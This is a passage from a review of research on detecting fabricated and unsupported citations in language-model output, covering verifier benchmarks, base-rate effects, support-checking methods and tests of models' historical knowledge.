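The team also traced 423 of the bad references by hand and found a unique real work behind 252 of them. CiteAnchor found the right work, or correctly reported that there was none, for 74.7% of the 423. The same model with ordinary web search did so for 58.4%. Most of the difference came from references with no traceable source, which CiteAnchor correctly identified 92.4% of the time and web search 31.0%. Fabricated references often appear on web pages. CiteAudit's procedure once accepted an invented survey because a page repeated its title and authors, even though the arXiv number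 in the reference belonged to a different paper.

### Thirteen verifiers on one benchmark

Developers usually test their own tools on their own references, which makes the results hard to compare. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, put many verifiers through the same test. Their benchmark, first released in July 2026, has 2,526 entries in BibTeX format. Of these, 1,036 describe real works, nearly all of them papers from five machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The other 1,490 contain errors of 14 types, grouped by how much work a person would need to find them:

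- The easy types are a DOI that does not work, an invented conference, placeholder authors such as John Doe, and a date in the future.
- The medium types are a real paper's authors with an invented title, a real title with someone else's authors, the wrong conference, a preprint cited as a published paper, a real DOI with invented details, details merged from several papers, and an author list with names missing.
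- The hard types are a title that is off by a word or two ("Attention Is All You Want" for "Attention Is All You Need"), a realistic but wholly invented work, and a preprint with the wrong venue and year.

The main comparison used 1,119 entries, 606 of them with errors. It covered a program that only checks whether the DOI works and 12 language models that judged each entry from memory. The team also tested models that could look up entries, and a rule-based tool of its own called bibtex-updater. These are some of the results:

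| Verifier | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| DOI check | 0.218 | 0.043 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.476 | 0.050 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.906 | 0.154 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.916 | 0.161 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.767 | 0.228 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.837 | 0.411 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.911 | 0.702 |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 0.967 | 0.478 |
| bibtex-updater | 0.820 | 0.051 |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.990 | 0.037 |

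False-positive rates among the 13 independent verifiers ranged from 0.043 for the DOI check to 0.702 for DeepSeek-V3.2, which found 91% of the errors largely because it flagged most entries. Small models were worse, and Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters generally flagged more than 95% of all entries, so their verdicts gave almost no information about which entries were wrong.

Models that judge from memory tend to treat unfamiliar papers as fake. On papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 76%, and eight of the 12 models flagged more than half of the correct entries. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed at about 7% in the same tests. It may have handled recent papers more carefully, or its training text may have included them.

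The rates are also unstable. Rewording the prompt alone changed a model's false-positive rate by up to 37 percentage points. Between May and September 2026, with the same prompt and model name, Claude Opus 4.7's detection rate rose from 0.752 to 0.906 and its false-positive rate from 0.072 to 0.154. A conference that tested a commercial model in spring could therefore get quite different results from it in autumn.

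### Why database lookups raised false alarms

Models can wrongly flag more real papers when given database access, even though lookups should help them recognize papers they do not remember. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 make up to five lookups per entry in sources such as Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv, its detection rate rose from 0.837 to 0.967, but its false-positive rate also rose, from 0.411 to 0.478. The false-positive rate more than tripled for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could call bibtex-updater.

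The models tended to flag an entry as soon as one search returned no match. Each database covers only part of the literature, so a real paper is often missing from at least one of them. A search that fails because of an error can also look like one that found nothing. During the tests, Semantic Scholar rejected the team's access key, and a verifier that treats such an error as "no record found" will flag real papers.

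To isolate the effect of this habit, the team searched Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv for every title and applied three rules to the same results:

| Rule for flagging an entry | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Missing from at least one database | 0.835 | 0.729 |
| Missing from at least two | 0.417 | 0.201 |
| Missing from all three | 0.251 | 0.049 |

The strictest rule reduced false alarms by a factor of 15 but missed three quarters of the errors. Many bad entries in the benchmark use the title of a real paper, so a title search will find a match. A verifier also has to compare the entry's other details with the paper's record.

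The rule-based tool bibtex-updater checks an entry's DOI and date, then searches Crossref, DBLP and Semantic Scholar. It picks the closest record, weighting the title at 70% and the authors at 30%, and compares the remaining fields one by one. If it finds no adequate record, it usually leaves the entry undecided. In the two-stage system, only undecided entries go to a language model, which can make up to five further lookups.

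This combination detected 99% of the errors with a false-positive rate of 0.037, the best result in the study. However, the language model contributed very little. The rules settled 882 of the 1,119 entries and passed the other 237 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which labeled 151 hallucinated and two valid and left 84 unresolved. The team counted the unresolved entries as flags, so flagging all 237 without using the model would have changed only two verdicts.

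Adding Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage helped more outside machine learning. On 152 correct biomedical references, bibtex-updater alone reached a verdict for only 29%, partly because it expects full author names and exact journal names. With the model added, the system reached a verdict on all of them, but its false-positive rate was 0.189. Historical monographs and archival records differ even more from conference papers, so the system would probably leave more of them undecided or wrongly flag them.

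The two-stage result is also probably too favorable because the team developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, and the error types partly match the tool's checks. For this reason, Kim and colleagues leave it out of their ranking and treat its scores as an upper bound.

### When fabricated references are rare

More than half of the entries in HALLMARK's main comparison are wrong. Bad references are much rarer in published papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.39% of references on arXiv are fabricated, or 39 in 10,000. When so few are fabricated, even a small false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct flags.

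Claude Opus 4.7, with a detection rate of 0.906, would flag 39 × 0.906, or about 35, of the fabricated references. With a false-positive rate of 0.154, it would also flag 9,961 × 0.154, or about 1,534, of the real ones. Only 35 of its 1,569 flags, about 2%, would be right. The same calculation for other verifiers gives:

| Verifier | Fabricated references flagged | Real references flagged | Share of flags that are right |
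|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 38 | 4,761 | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35 | 1,534 | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19 | 498 | 3.6% |
| bibtex-updater | 32 | 508 | 5.9% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39 | 369 | 9.5% |

Even with the two-stage system, more than nine in ten flags would be wrong. CiteAnchor's rates on real manuscripts, which come from a different test, would give about 32 correct flags and 186 false ones, so 14% would be right.

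An author who submits a paper with 50 correct references would receive about two false flags on average from the two-stage system and about eight from Claude Opus 4.7. If false flags are independent, about 85% of such papers would get at least one from the two-stage system.

The results depend heavily on the base rate. Kim and colleagues use 2% as a realistic rate for conferences, which raises the share of correct flags to 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 35% for the two-stage system. They acknowledge that published counts of affected papers do not determine the rate per reference.

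The benchmark's mix of errors also differs from the mix in real papers. HALLMARK spreads its errors fairly evenly across the types, but 40 of the 72 real cases the team classified were wholly invented works. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 100 fabricated references from papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, which found that 66% were wholly invented and 27% changed some details of a real work. In Tong and colleagues' collection, by contrast, about 60% of the bad references led to a real work, most often with the wrong authors listed.

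GPT-5.1 detected 93% of the benchmark's invented works but only 45% of the real titles attributed to the wrong authors, so its detection rate could be higher in papers where most errors are inventions. A higher rate would barely change the share of flags that are correct. If Claude Opus 4.7 caught every fabricated reference in the example, it would raise 39 correct flags instead of 35, and the 1,534 false flags would remain.

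### Five public tools on three documents

False-positive rates can be much higher on ordinary reference lists than on clean database entries. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five freely available tools in July 2026 on 104 references from three scholarly documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33, including wrong titles, authors, venues and DOIs.

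| Tool | Bad references flagged (of 33) | Correct references flagged (of 71) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 (97%) | 36 (51%) | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 (94%) | 34 (48%) | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 (88%) | 28 (39%) | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 (73%) | 53 (75%) | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 (55%) | 20 (28%) | 47% |

Nearly a third of these references were bad, but even the best tool's flags were right only about half the time. HalRef flagged correct references slightly more often than bad ones, so its flags were not evidence of a problem on this test. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed almost half of the bad references. It searches only local copies of three databases, one covering arXiv preprints and two covering computer science or computational linguistics.

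Badalova and Mayr attribute the errors to faulty extraction from PDFs, sensitivity to formatting, gaps in the databases and limits on how often a program can query them. Their sample is small, and one document supplied 26 of the 33 bad references, so the ranking of the tools is uncertain. The high rate of false alarms is harder to dismiss, because every tool wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the correct references.

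### Is a real work with the wrong venue hallucinated?

Tools give different results partly because their definitions differ. A reader can still find a real paper if the citation names the wrong conference. Unlike Walters and Wilder, CiteAudit and CiteTracer group such a reference with invented works, under the labels "fake" and "hallucinated".

Conferences also disagree about what counts as a hallucinated reference. Kim and colleagues compared the 2026 rules of three large ones. ICML, a machine learning conference, counted a reference as hallucinated only if nobody could find a document with a similar title. It explicitly excluded wrong venues, swapped author lists and a few missing authors. ICLR, another machine learning conference, also counted references with "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information". ACL, the main conference in computational linguistics, made hallucinated references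 grounds for rejection without defining the term.

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education research, uses an intermediate standard for calling a reference hallucinated. The reference must contain verifiably fabricated information, and repeated searches must fail to find a matching publication. A reference that merely leaves out authors or the venue does not count as hallucinated.

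The definition affects which verifier looks best. In four of HALLMARK's 14 error types, the work exists and only its description is wrong. These types cover the wrong conference, the preprint cited as published, the incomplete author list and the preprint with the wrong venue and year, and they make up about a quarter of the erroneous entries. Kim and colleagues scored 20 setups under three definitions on a second set of 831 entries. They used a correlation between verdicts and correct labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

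| Treatment of the four types | bibtex-updater | bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Count as hallucinated | 0.738 | 0.941 |
| Left out of the test | 0.845 | 0.936 |
| Count as correct references | 0.688 | 0.668 |

The two-stage system flags 99% of these entries, so its score rises if they count as hallucinated and falls if they count as correct. Under the last definition, bibtex-updater alone ranks first, and 16 of the 20 setups change rank.

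Scores on these four types may also be inflated. A simple program that used only surface features, such as the length of each field and the number of authors, detected 47% of these entries with a false-positive rate of 0.045. It didn't look anything up, so it was probably detecting traces of how the team had made the entries.

An editor preparing a paper for print needs to know about every wrong detail, while a program chair looking for misconduct needs to know about invented works. A wrong venue is weak evidence of misconduct, because people have always made such mistakes. Abbonato cites studies from before language models were widely used in which 25% to 54% of references contained at least one inaccuracy. A tool that reports which detail is wrong, as CiteTracer does, can serve both the editor and the chair.

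### Screening papers and court filings

ICLR used an automatic checker on submissions to its 2026 conference and rejected papers without review if people confirmed that the papers contained hallucinated references. According to Kim and colleagues, the organizers reported a significant false-positive rate. Li and colleagues collected 807 fabricated references from 647 of the rejected submissions and ran CiteTracer on them. It classified 796 as hallucinated and 11 as doubtful. Since all 807 were fabricated, this result doesn't show how often CiteTracer wrongly flags real references.

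Other conferences have taken similar steps. ACL's organizers checked the final versions of accepted papers for 2026 and found references to non-existent works in more than 100. ICML and ACM CCS, a computer security conference, announced policies like ICLR's. Tong and colleagues write that NeurIPS also ran automatic checks in 2026 and passed the flagged references to human reviewers, but their source is a Reddit discussion. The previous year, the company GPTZero found hallucinated references in 53 of the 4,841 papers that NeurIPS accepted.

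In a 2026 news story cited by Badalova and Mayr, *Nature* reported that researchers who use hallucinated references would face a ban from the preprint server arXiv. A ban affects an author's later work too, so wrongly flagging a real reference could do more damage at arXiv than at a single conference.

Court decisions are easier to look up than most scholarly works. A US case citation gives a volume of a published series and the page where the decision begins. For example, 576 U.S. 644 is the citation for the 2015 decision on same-sex marriage. Free Law Project, a nonprofit that runs the CourtListener database, offers a free tool that extracts such citations from a text and searches for them. The tool covers case law but not statutes or journal articles.

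A legal verifier has to compare the case name as well as the volume and page numbers. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Some of the invented decisions had the volume and page numbers of real but unrelated ones, so a search by number alone would have found a match.

Most flags are wrong at realistic base rates, so a person needs to check each one before anyone acts on it. Kim and colleagues describe a flag as an accusation against a named author. Li and colleagues note that even a confirmed error does not show that the author meant to deceive. Badalova and Mayr recommend comparing the DOI, title, authors and venue by hand whenever a tool reports a mismatch or finds no record.

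People also make mistakes when a work is hard to find. Kim and colleagues audited their own benchmark and found that 52 entries they had labelled as hallucinated were real papers. A reviewer who cannot find a work should ask the author for a copy or a link before rejecting the paper that cites it.

The time this review takes depends on how many references are screened. Kim and colleagues estimate that a conference with 10,000 submissions and 50 references in each could run bibtex-updater on all 500,000 references in about 42 hours. With a false-positive rate of 0.051, the tool would wrongly flag about 25,000 of them. At five minutes per flag, checking those would take more than 2,000 hours.

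Authors who check their own references before submission have a much smaller task, and they often have the source at hand. For them, Kim and colleagues recommend a verifier with a high detection rate, even if it raises more false alarms. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the verifier, an author would have to look up about eight false alarms in a list of 50 references.

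## Checking that a source supports the claim

A real reference can still fail to support the claim it is cited for. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,979 citations from OpenEvidence, an AI tool for doctors that searches the medical literature. The study confirmed none as fabricated, but it did not test whether the cited papers supported the tool's answers.

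Testing support is harder because the checker needs the text of the source, not just a catalogue record, and the text may be behind a paywall or exist only in print. The checker then has to find the relevant passage, perhaps one footnote in a 400-page book, and decide whether it means what the claim says. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge. The cited paper exists and its details are correct, but SimpleQA questions had to have answers that should not change over time.

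### From an answer to a score

Most automatic checks follow the same steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims and notes which citations belong to each. It replaces pronouns with names so that each claim makes sense by itself.
2. Software fetches the cited sources and selects the passages closest to the claim.
3. A judge, usually another model, reads the claim and the passages and decides whether they support it fully, partially or not at all.

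Two measures summarize the verdicts: citation recall, the share of claims that their citations support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support their claim. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues had people rate AI search engines on similar measures. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, the first benchmark to calculate such measures automatically.

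Suppose a model answers a question about Lübeck's sailors with four claims and five citations, all invented for this example:

| Claim | Citation | What the cited passage says | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchants paid their sailors in silver coin | 1 | They paid in silver coin | Full |
| Same claim | 2 | Nothing about wages | None |
| Sailors received half their wages before sailing and half on their return | 3 | They received half before sailing | Partial |
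| Cooks earned more than ordinary sailors | 4 | Cooks earned more | Full |
| In bad years, merchants paid in salt | 5 | Many writers claim this, but the accounts show otherwise | None |

If only full support counts, the recall is 2/4, or 50%, and the precision is 2/5, or 40%. With half credit for partial support, the recall is 2.5/4, or 62.5%, and the precision is 2.5/5, or 50%. A study that counts whole answers would record this one as not fully supported.

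ALCE's judge is a model trained to classify whether one text follows from another. It checks each claim against all its cited passages together, so two sources that each support half of a claim can jointly support it. If the combined passages do not support the claim, all its citations score 0 for precision. If they do, a citation still scores 0 when its passage alone does not support the claim but the other passages together do.

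This rule can penalize sources that only partly support a claim. If one source supports the whole claim and another supports half of it, ALCE treats the second as irrelevant, although a human rater would give it credit. ALCE's verdicts matched human ratings 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. Huang and Hu (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, used support and relevance as training rewards, as DR Tulu later did.

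### Medical answers

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of check to health questions. Its system, SourceCheckup, tested seven models on 800 questions, which produced about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported by their sources, and some contradicted them. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one.

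The two figures for GPT-4o suggest that its errors were concentrated in some of the answers. If errors occurred independently at the same rate per statement, they would affect 51% of answers with two statements and a larger share of longer answers.

Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), an article by four of the researchers, describes an earlier version of the study, which tested five models on 1,200 questions. The team based the questions on Mayo Clinic pages for patients, a reference work for doctors and a Reddit forum. GPT-4 acted as the judge. Doctors reviewed hundreds of statements with their sources, and GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another. The test was fairly lenient because it counted a statement as supported if any source in the answer backed it.

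The article gives two examples of unsupported statements from GPT-4 with search. One was that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all groups, but the cited study had found no support for that assumption. The other gave 360 joules as the recommended starting dose for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction. The cited source discussed only biphasic devices, which send current both ways and use less energy. The second error is easy to miss because the source is about defibrillators.

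Newer models still make many citation errors in medicine, but not all of these are cases where the source fails to support the claim. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarizes a study in which Shin and colleagues had three models write 270 reviews of cardiology topics with web search, then compared all 8,050 references with PubMed. They found problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 29.6% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. The rate did not differ significantly between heavily and lightly researched topics.

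Only 0.6% of the bad references were pure fabrications. In 77%, the PubMed identifier led to a different article, so the study mostly measures distorted citations. An incorrect identifier does not establish that a real paper was cited for a claim it never made, which is how Yesil Science describes the problem. A reader who searched for the title might find the intended paper and see that it supports the claim.

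Shin and colleagues propose a version of Chain-of-Verification, a 2023 technique in which a model writes questions about its own draft, answers them separately and corrects the draft. On 270 references that experts had checked, their system caught 60 of the 62 bad ones and wrongly flagged 1.4% of the others. If it kept those rates on GPT-5.5's references, about nine in ten flags would be right. That share is far higher than the existence checkers achieve on published papers, largely because bad references are much rarer there.

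### Searching for the source again

A checker can also look for a suitable source itself and compare the result with the citation. In *CiteGuard*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025) built such a system before they trained AttriCite. Like AttriCite, it searches Semantic Scholar for the paper whose citation is missing from a passage. It can also request the sentences around the passage, search inside the text of papers and look for a phrase in a particular paper before choosing.

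On 130 passages from computer science papers, CiteGuard found the author's citation 68.1% of the time with DeepSeek-R1, close to the human score of 69.2%. With GPT-4o, it found the citation 45.1% of the time, compared with 35.4% for an earlier system that could search only titles and abstracts and often failed to open PDFs. The DeepSeek-R1 version cost about half a cent per passage.

These scores again measure agreement with the author, not support for the claim. An editor who used the DeepSeek-R1 version to flag every citation that differed from its suggestion would flag about a third of the authors' original citations. Many of its alternatives were also reasonable. When Choi and colleagues counted other papers that human reviewers considered appropriate, the first suggestion was acceptable 71.6% of the time, and at least one of five was acceptable 82.6% of the time. CiteGuard is therefore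 more useful for suggesting a replacement than for proving a citation wrong.

CiteGuard also depends on its database. In a test with a different model, Kimi-K2, it found the author's citation 28.3% of the time on 20 biomedical passages, compared with 59.7% on the computer science passages.

### Conversations of several turns

HalluHard tests whether sources support a model's claims in conversations. It has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions. Every prompt in the first three fields requires citations for factual claims. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions from each of those fields and checked up to five claims per answer.

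Their judge runs up to five rounds of web searches for each claim and opens the most promising sources, including PDFs. It extracts about 1,500 words of relevant text and gives separate verdicts on the reference and on the content. A claim counts as hallucinated if either fails.

The published rates for questions about research papers make it possible to separate bad references from real ones that do not support the claim. The third column is the total minus the share with bad references:

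| Model | Bad reference | Real reference, no support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models. But for GPT-5.2 Thinking, it barely changed the share of claims with a source that was real but did not support them. Many claims that would have had a bad reference without search now had a real one that did not support them.

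Claude Opus 4.5's better result may be partly due to the sources it chose. Fan and colleagues found that Claude cited encyclopedic pages much more often than GPT, which cited research papers more often. Many papers were available mainly as PDFs that the models could not open from the search results, so the models may have described papers they had not read. An encyclopedia page is easier to summarize correctly, but a researcher may prefer a citation to the original study.

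Search did not reduce GPT-5.2 Thinking's hallucination rate in law, which was 33.5% without search and 35.6% with it. This fits the earlier finding that legal research tools can retrieve a real case and describe it wrongly.

In the fields with citations, error rates rose during a conversation. Each new answer depends on the whole conversation, including the model's own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared later, so checking each answer before asking the next question would prevent some later errors. The models date from late 2025, and stronger ones have replaced them.

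### Repairing unsupported claims

An editor who finds an unsupported claim can delete it, look for another source or rewrite the claim to match the evidence. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, automated the last two options for text that a model had already written, with or without citations:

1. A model writes questions that cover each statement in the text.
2. Software searches Google for each question, cuts the top five pages into four-sentence passages and keeps the most relevant passage.
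3. The model decides whether the text and the passage imply the same answer to the question.
4. If they disagree, the model edits the text as little as possible. Software rejects an edit that changes more than 50 characters or half the length of the text.
5. The system attaches up to five passages as evidence.

Deleting everything doubtful, or replacing the text with a retrieved page, would produce perfect support. Gao, Dai and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the original survived:

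preservation = 1 − changed characters / original length

One example in RARR's instructions is about the nasal cycle, in which the nostrils take turns carrying most of the air. The draft states that they switch about every 45 minutes during sleep. A retrieved article gives an average of about two hours, so the model replaces "45 minutes" with "2 hours". This edit changes 7 of 170 characters, which gives a preservation score of 0.96. The score is 0 if an edit changes the original intent.

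The example also has a flaw. The edited sentence matches the number in the quoted article but applies it to sleep, which the article does not mention. The article gives only a general average, so a strict judge could still call the support partial.

RARR improved how well sources supported the text, while preserving much more of the original wording than earlier editing systems. But it edits a claim only when it detects a disagreement with the evidence it retrieves, so a claim can stay in the text if the search finds nothing about it.

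Some repairs don't change an answer's wording. Gao, Yen and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall. On questions that Wikipedia can answer, recall rose from 73.6% to 84.8%, while the share of expected facts that the answers included barely changed, from 40.4% to 40.2%. But the same automatic judge both chose and scored the answers, which favors answers that the judge overrates. On a sample that people also rated, the automatic score rose by 8.6 percentage points and the human score by only 4.6.

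Attaching sources to a finished answer worked badly. In one test, ChatGPT answered the same questions from memory, and software then cited the closest passage for each sentence. Citation recall was only 26.7%, although the answers contained nearly as many of the expected facts (38.3%). Many sentences were correct but did not resemble any retrieved passage closely enough for the software to match them.

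*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a more recent medical system that checks and corrects individual claims after a model has answered using retrieved documents. The system traces each claim to its evidence, so a doctor can see which parts of a long answer a document supports.

Automatically repairing citations can also raise a system's score without making its sources support its claims any better. A review on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, discusses a medical writing system whose citation integrity score rose from 40.0 to 90.9 after its developers added automatic repair. The reviewer objects that the developers checked only whether the replacement references existed in Crossref or PubMed, not whether they were relevant. Such a repair could replace a fabricated citation with a real one that doesn't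 support the claim, which is harder to detect.

### Errors by the judge

Automatic judges are less reliable on support than on existence. Two postgraduate students independently checked more than 120 claims from ten HalluHard answers about research papers, which took about ten hours. Fan and colleagues compared three automatic judges with the verdicts on which the students had settled:

| Comparison | Agreement on the reference | Agreement on support |
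|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE, which reads only search snippets | 94.0% | 81.8% |

There are so few claims that HalluHard's judge leads the OpenAI model on support by only about four verdicts. SAFE, an older and widely used method, did worse, probably because it relies on snippets. A snippet may omit the sentence that supports a claim, or contain an ambiguous phrase that seems to confirm a false one.

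A judge's mistakes distort a low rate of unsupported claims more than a high one. Suppose a judge is right 88% of the time, whether or not the source supports the claim. If 30% of claims lack support, the measured rate will be 0.30 × 0.88 + 0.70 × 0.12, or about 35%. If only 5% lack support, it will be about 16%, more than three times the true rate. As models improve, researchers will need better judges or more human checking to measure the errors that remain.

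A judge rejects too many correct citations when it can't read the full source. When Choi and colleagues asked GPT-4o to assess citations that human authors had chosen, it accepted only 16% to 17% of them after reading the abstracts and 36% to 38% after reading the full papers. Small differences in terminology could make it reject a correct citation. For a paywalled article or a print-only book, "cannot determine" is a more accurate verdict than "unsupported", and a study should report how often its judge gave that verdict.

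Even a perfect judge would compare the claim only with the source, which can support the claim and still be wrong. Gao, Dai and colleagues avoid calling their method fact-checking for this reason. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, treats the adequacy of a source as a separate question that depends on factors such as its date, study design and population. Historians similarly ask who wrote a document, when and why. A chronicle written a century after a siege may fully support a claim about the number of dead, even if the chronicler invented the figure.

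## How often models are wrong about history

Checking a claim about the past requires reading the cited source and knowing which other records survive, how historians interpret them and what the claim leaves out. Researchers have tested models on historical questions in several ways, and the best scores range from 28 to 97 out of 100, mostly because the tests differ.

### Errors, distortions and disagreements

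An answer can differ from a history book in several ways, and not all of them are errors:

- A wrong date is usually the easiest error to find. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, give an example question set in "the 46th year of Qianlong (1749)". The Chinese emperor's first full year was 1736, so the 46th was 1781.
- An invented event never happened. Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, asked for a museum label about a major Soviet industrial accident of 1957, the year a nuclear waste tank exploded near Kyshtym in the Urals. A model described a dam breach that killed hundreds of people.
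- A distorted account describes a real event misleadingly. Ortu and colleagues' examples include calling a famine that a state caused "agricultural difficulties".
- A legitimate disagreement is not an error. Hauser, Kondor and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models’ Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, note that estimates of the Roman Empire's peak population run from 50 million to over 150 million. A model that answers "60 million" is within that range, but it misleads the reader if it presents the number as settled.

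Distorted accounts are hard to catch because every sentence in them may be true. Methods that split an answer into atomic claims and check each one don't detect omissions.

The surviving record is also uneven. Historians know more about Europe and North America than about most of the Global South, and more about recent centuries than ancient ones. Where direct evidence is missing, they infer from what they have. Failing to find a source is therefore weaker evidence that a claim is false when the claim is about a small Pacific kingdom than when it is about Victorian London.

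When models answer questions about how people thought in the past, they can also make anachronistic errors, giving a period ideas, knowledge or language it did not have. For *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. Many require the model to answer as a particular kind of writer would have. Others depend on something nobody knew at the time, so the model should decline to answer.

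Some questions about history can have several right answers. One example is how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India. In 1882, a commission of the colonial government credited Macaulay. In 1922, the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu credited Indians, because they had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote on the subject. A model asked to write as Basu is wrong if it gives the commission's view.

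None of the models that Underwood and colleagues tested represented the period fully persuasively, apparently in part because they learned mostly from modern text. One test used fill-in-the-blank questions and took the completion a model rated most probable as its answer. A model trained only on historical text got 39.5% right, compared with 18.2% for a model of the same size trained on web text. But when models had to write their own answers, commercial models did better than those trained only on old text.

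### Facts about 600 societies

HiST-LLM, by Hauser and colleagues, tests simpler facts. Its questions come from the Seshat Global History Databank, which holds about 36,000 facts on more than 600 societies, mostly from between the Neolithic period and the Industrial Revolution. Each question names a society, a period and a characteristic, such as writing. The model answers "present", "absent", "inferred present" or "inferred absent". The inferred answers are for cases with little direct evidence, so a model has to know both the fact and whether historians inferred it.

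A program that always answered "present" would be right on 47% of the questions. Hauser and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on each of the four answers. The same program would score 100% on "present" and 0% on the other three answers, for a balanced accuracy of 25%, the same as random guessing.

GPT-4-Turbo did best, at 46%. The last column gives the plain share of right answers, as listed on Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page:

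| Model | Balanced, four choices | Balanced, two choices | Plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 46.0% | 60.0% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o | 44.7% | 63.2% | 50.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.8% | 62.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 39.5% | 62.6% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39.0% | 60.2% | 48.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.6% | 57.9% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.6% | 57.6% | 38.9% |
| Always "present" | 25.0% | 50.0% | 47.0% |

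Two of the seven models gave fewer right answers than a program that always says "present". The models had difficulty telling evidence from inference, and also with choosing just between present and absent. On that choice, GPT-4-Turbo scored 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

GPT-4-Turbo scored 49% on Latin America, 44% on Europe and 38% on Oceania. It scored 55% on the period from 8000 to 6000 BCE but 39% on the period since 1500 CE, even though far more records survive from recent centuries. Hauser and colleagues suggest that models perform well on early societies because knowledge of them is limited, and poorly on later ones because they are more complex.

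An answer that disagrees with Seshat may still be correct, because the database relies mostly on English-language scholarship and experts had reviewed only 14,000 of its 36,000 facts. But the team expects expert review to change fewer than 5% of entries, which is too few to explain the models' low scores.

The age of the models is a bigger limitation. The team tested seven models in August 2024, and Stanford's page still lists only those. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey, reports that nobody had systematically compared reasoning models with others on historical tasks. Current models would probably score higher on HiST-LLM, but how much higher is unknown.

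### A school exam and a specialist test

Newer models do very well on history questions for school students. In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the 2023 to 2025 history papers from the *matura*, the Polish school-leaving exam. The 112 questions cover Polish and world history. Most come with texts, maps, photographs or tables, and each paper ends with an essay. The models answered every question three times, and an experienced examiner checked the marks against the official guidelines.

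Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2%, while students averaged 44.1%. The weakest model did at least as well as 94% of the students.

The top two models did about equally well on Polish and world history. The other six scored 2.3 to 10.8 percentage points lower on Polish history than on world history. Grok 4, for example, scored 97.6% on world history and 91.7% on Polish history. Scores varied most on questions about the twentieth century, including communist Poland.

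Trzoss and colleagues describe two recurring errors. In "temporal disorientation", the model names the right people or ideas but puts them in the wrong period or order. In "source decontextualization", it treats a document as plain information about the world and ignores who wrote it and when.

One question was which of several documents came first. Both Gemini models and Grok 4 answered correctly every time, and GPT-5.4 answered correctly once in three attempts. The other four models recognized the documents but never answered correctly. A historian who relied on one of those four to arrange sources by date could get a wrong chronology, stated confidently.

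The essay marks are a poor measure of historical judgment. Some topics required an argument against the given thesis, but GPT-5.4 failed to do so in two thirds of its attempts. Essays that argued the wrong side averaged 14.68 points out of 15, compared with 14.69 for essays that argued the right side.

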